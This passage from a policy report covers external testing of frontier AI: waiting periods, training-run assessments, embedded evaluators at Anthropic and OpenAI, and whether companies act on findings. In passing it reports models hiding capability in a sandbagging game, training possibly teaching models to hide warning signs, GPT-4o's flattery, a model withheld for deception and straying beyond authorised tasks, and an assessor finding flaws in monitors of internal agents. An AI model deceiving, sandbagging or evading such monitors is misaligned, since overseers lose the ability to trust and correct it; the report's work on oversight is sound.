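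The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last model that completed the waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang worries that a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. But the exemptions for training and testing leave a large gap. They would probably have allowed the Hugging Face incident, which happened during training and testing.

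Anthropic has adopted a shorter and narrower wait, which its chief executive announced as a voluntary first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Anthropic describes this as an experiment. The pledge does not restrict other internal uses, and it does not itself require any testing.

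The invented model with 100 flaws gives a rough idea of what a team could find in periods like these. The table assumes that one team tests the same checkpoint every weekday.

| Period | Working days | Flaws found (of 100) | Hard flaws found (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 10 calendar days | About 7 | 21 | 2 |
| 14 calendar days | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| 20 business days | 20 | 35 | 6 |
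| 60 calendar days | About 43 | 48 | 12 |
| 90 calendar days | About 64 | 55 | 16 |

Going from 3 working days to 20 adds 22 findings, while the next 44 days add only 20. Most of the hard flaws remain undiscovered even after the longest wait.

### The cost of waiting

Longer windows can delay releases. They also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to supervise the work, as Charnock and colleagues note in their January paper on access for outside assessors. But the extra time can help the developer, because assessors can repeat tests that wrongly made the model look dangerous. The delay may be shorter than the window if assessors test while the developer finishes its own checks.

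Delaying only the public release can leave the developer free to use a powerful model that hardly anyone outside the company has examined. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project warns against such delays unless development and internal use stop for the same period. It cites Anthropic's decision to withhold a Claude Mythos model from the public for at least four months as an example of a release delay.

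Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect using a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly weaker.

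That result is disappointing for people who want to slow AI down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies need to stop. For developers, though, the delay is considerable, since a two-month wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months in this model. The estimate doesn't include the revenue a company might lose.

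Changing checkpoints cause a harder problem. If the wait applies to one exact version, every fix restarts it, and a developer that changes the model each week could never complete a 10-day wait. Restarting the wait would also discourage developers from fixing what assessors find. If the wait instead starts with the first checkpoint, the developer could replace the model on the last day. annawang suggests a possible compromise of starting the wait with any version similar enough to the final one. Someone would have to decide which changes are small enough not to restart the wait, perhaps after a short retest of the parts that changed.

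A minimum can also become the norm. A developer that has allowed the EU code's minimum of 20 business days can cite the code when an assessor asks for 40, even if the assessor needs to build a new test. UK AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy network, so 20 days would have been far too short. The code allows longer periods, but assessors who depend on the developer's goodwill may find it hard to insist on them.

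### Assessments of the training run

Another approach is to begin during training. Apollo Research divides its proposed training-run assessments into three types, which require different kinds of access.

| Type | What assessors examine | What they might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Intermediate versions of the model and their written reasoning | Bad tendencies that appear during training and later disappear from view |
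| Data inspections | Training examples, practice tasks, reward signals and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and which part of it did |
| Process reviews | A log of the developer's corrections and the reasons for them | Repeated corrections that may have taught the model to hide warning signs |

These assessments would mainly address problems that fall outside tests of only the final checkpoint. Such tests can't show whether the model behaved the same way on its real training tasks. Data inspections could show this, and could also help distinguish a single faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to replace, from a weak pressure spread across hundreds of tasks.

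Apollo thinks developers could start immediately with a simple version, in which they run an outsider's tests on their own checkpoints and return the transcripts. Letting assessors query the checkpoints themselves would be better, because they could follow up on surprising answers. For data inspections, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The developer could also run the assessor's grading prompts over the data and return just the scores.

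Because this work can happen during training, Apollo does not expect it to delay releases. The greater difficulty is that assessors need access to develop good methods, but developers are reluctant to give sensitive access to people whose methods are unproven. Nobody yet knows how many corrections are too many. Apollo doubts that developers will welcome the assessments as free help with debugging, because developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful.

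Developers already do some of this work internally. In July 2026 Apollo Research only intended to do it as an outside assessor. By late September it had taken steps towards working inside AI companies, according to its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders have roughly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that a METR staff member tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. In three weeks, the assessor attacked some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours of work, less than the four-person Team A could do in a week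 of access. Access therefore probably contributed more to the result than long hours did, although METR did not run the same search from outside.

In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed their companies to embedded assessments. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Charnock, Williams and the other GovAI researchers list seven questions that companies and assessors have to settle.

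| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How should they gather information? | Access to systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long should it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
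| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
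| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually governments if problems remain unresolved |

The recommendations address all three reasons assessments miss problems. Continuous work removes the release deadline, employee-like access widens the scope, and a named senior employee is accountable for the response. GovAI's researchers also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress. The minimum scope still covers only risks from the company's internal use of AI, so assessors could miss problems with a public product.

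Hosting assessors takes up staff time, and the assessors might learn trade secrets or reveal something embarrassing. Developers can reduce those risks by supervising assessors, restricting what they take offsite and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures could also make the work slower and less independent.

More than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded assessments on 18 September. They set five minimum conditions:

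- The assessors must be independent and have full editorial control.
- Each company should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Assessors should publish their methods and evidence, and speak freely to the company's board.
- The company must not retaliate over unflattering findings.
- Assessors should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to data from customers and other third parties.

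The letter allows companies to remove sensitive information before publication, but only through a time-limited process. It describes embedded work as an addition to wider public transparency and access for other researchers.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful once companies let outsiders in. In the sandbagging game, for example, the blue team had the access it needed to expose Oak but ran out of time to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to prove or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would give readers a definite result, though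 assessors would also need time to look for dangers that no claim covers.

### The first embedded assessments

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. If all six worked full-time, they would put in about 3,100 hours a quarter, far more than any short pre-release window allows. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian article for InternetUA, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require METR to remove information in narrow, agreed categories, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

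METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published soon afterwards, shows how much such removals can matter. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts could reasonably disagree.

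The access still allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after 15 July, so readers learned of the disagreement long after Anthropic might have needed to act on it.

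Anthropic also has agreements with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. The open letter asks that assessors have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture earns money helping clients use AI, so the public would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

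OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

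### More teams, earlier preparation and later searches

Developers can also add teams without lengthening the testing window. If a second team with the same skills tests the invented model for 20 days, the two teams together find 47 flaws, compared with 35 for one team. Suppose instead that the second team has different skills, so that it finds half of the first team's hard flaws as easily as the first finds medium ones, but has as much trouble with the medium ones as the first has with the hard ones. Together the teams then find about 55 flaws, as many as one team would in 64 working days. This is the best argument for hiring assessors with different backgrounds, and the HackerOne data fit it fairly well. But each new team needs its own model access and staff support, and teams that share a capped connection may only slow each other down.

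Assessors can save time by preparing before the checkpoint arrives. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training, which would help assessors build suitably hard tests in advance. The EU code encourages developers to share testing methods and software, so that each team doesn't have to build its own. However, a bug in a shared harness could mislead every team at once, and their agreement would make the wrong result look more reliable. Widely shared tasks are also more likely to end up in training data. Teams could reduce these risks by sharing set-up tools but keeping some of their tasks private.

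A staged release lets a small group use the model first. Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in 10 million uses, and the developer expects a billion uses in total. The failure has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a first stage of 10 million uses. If someone notices it, a fix at that point would prevent almost all of the 100 failures expected in a full release. For this to work, the early users have to resemble later ones. The trial users of the GPT-4o update liked its flattery, and the approved organisations that use Anthropic's Mythos models may never try to misuse them.

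Bug bounties can continue the search after release, when thousands of people can look for problems that a few assessors missed. The EU code lists bug bounties as one way to check the security of developers' public-facing systems. The organiser can still exclude an important flaw by setting the scope too narrowly, as FINN.no found with its exposed access key. Attackers also have access to the same product during the search. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

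### Whether findings change decisions

More findings prevent harm only if someone acts on them. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 1,120 findings in 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 that met their definition of significant risk, 154 (86 percent) received no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company.

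The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked a change, such as a new safeguard, to the finding. Companies may have quietly fixed some of the problems in the other 86 percent of findings, so 14 percent is closer to a minimum for how often they responded. The public can't verify undocumented responses, though. Casper also helped write the GovAI paper and signed the open letter, so he already favoured stronger outside oversight.

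The researchers found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The share of flaws a developer acts on can matter more than the length of the assessment. In the invented example, a developer that acts on half of the 13 flaws found in a three-day assessment fixes six or seven, while one that acts on only 14 percent of the 35 flaws found in a 20-day assessment fixes about five.

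Test findings sometimes stop a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is strong evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay because of its own tests, but it doesn't show that an outside assessor's finding would have had the same effect.

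### Legislation

US federal law does not yet require developers to act on such findings. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act would place government assessors inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. The auditor checks whether the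 developer has complied with the act, rather than searching new models for flaws before release.
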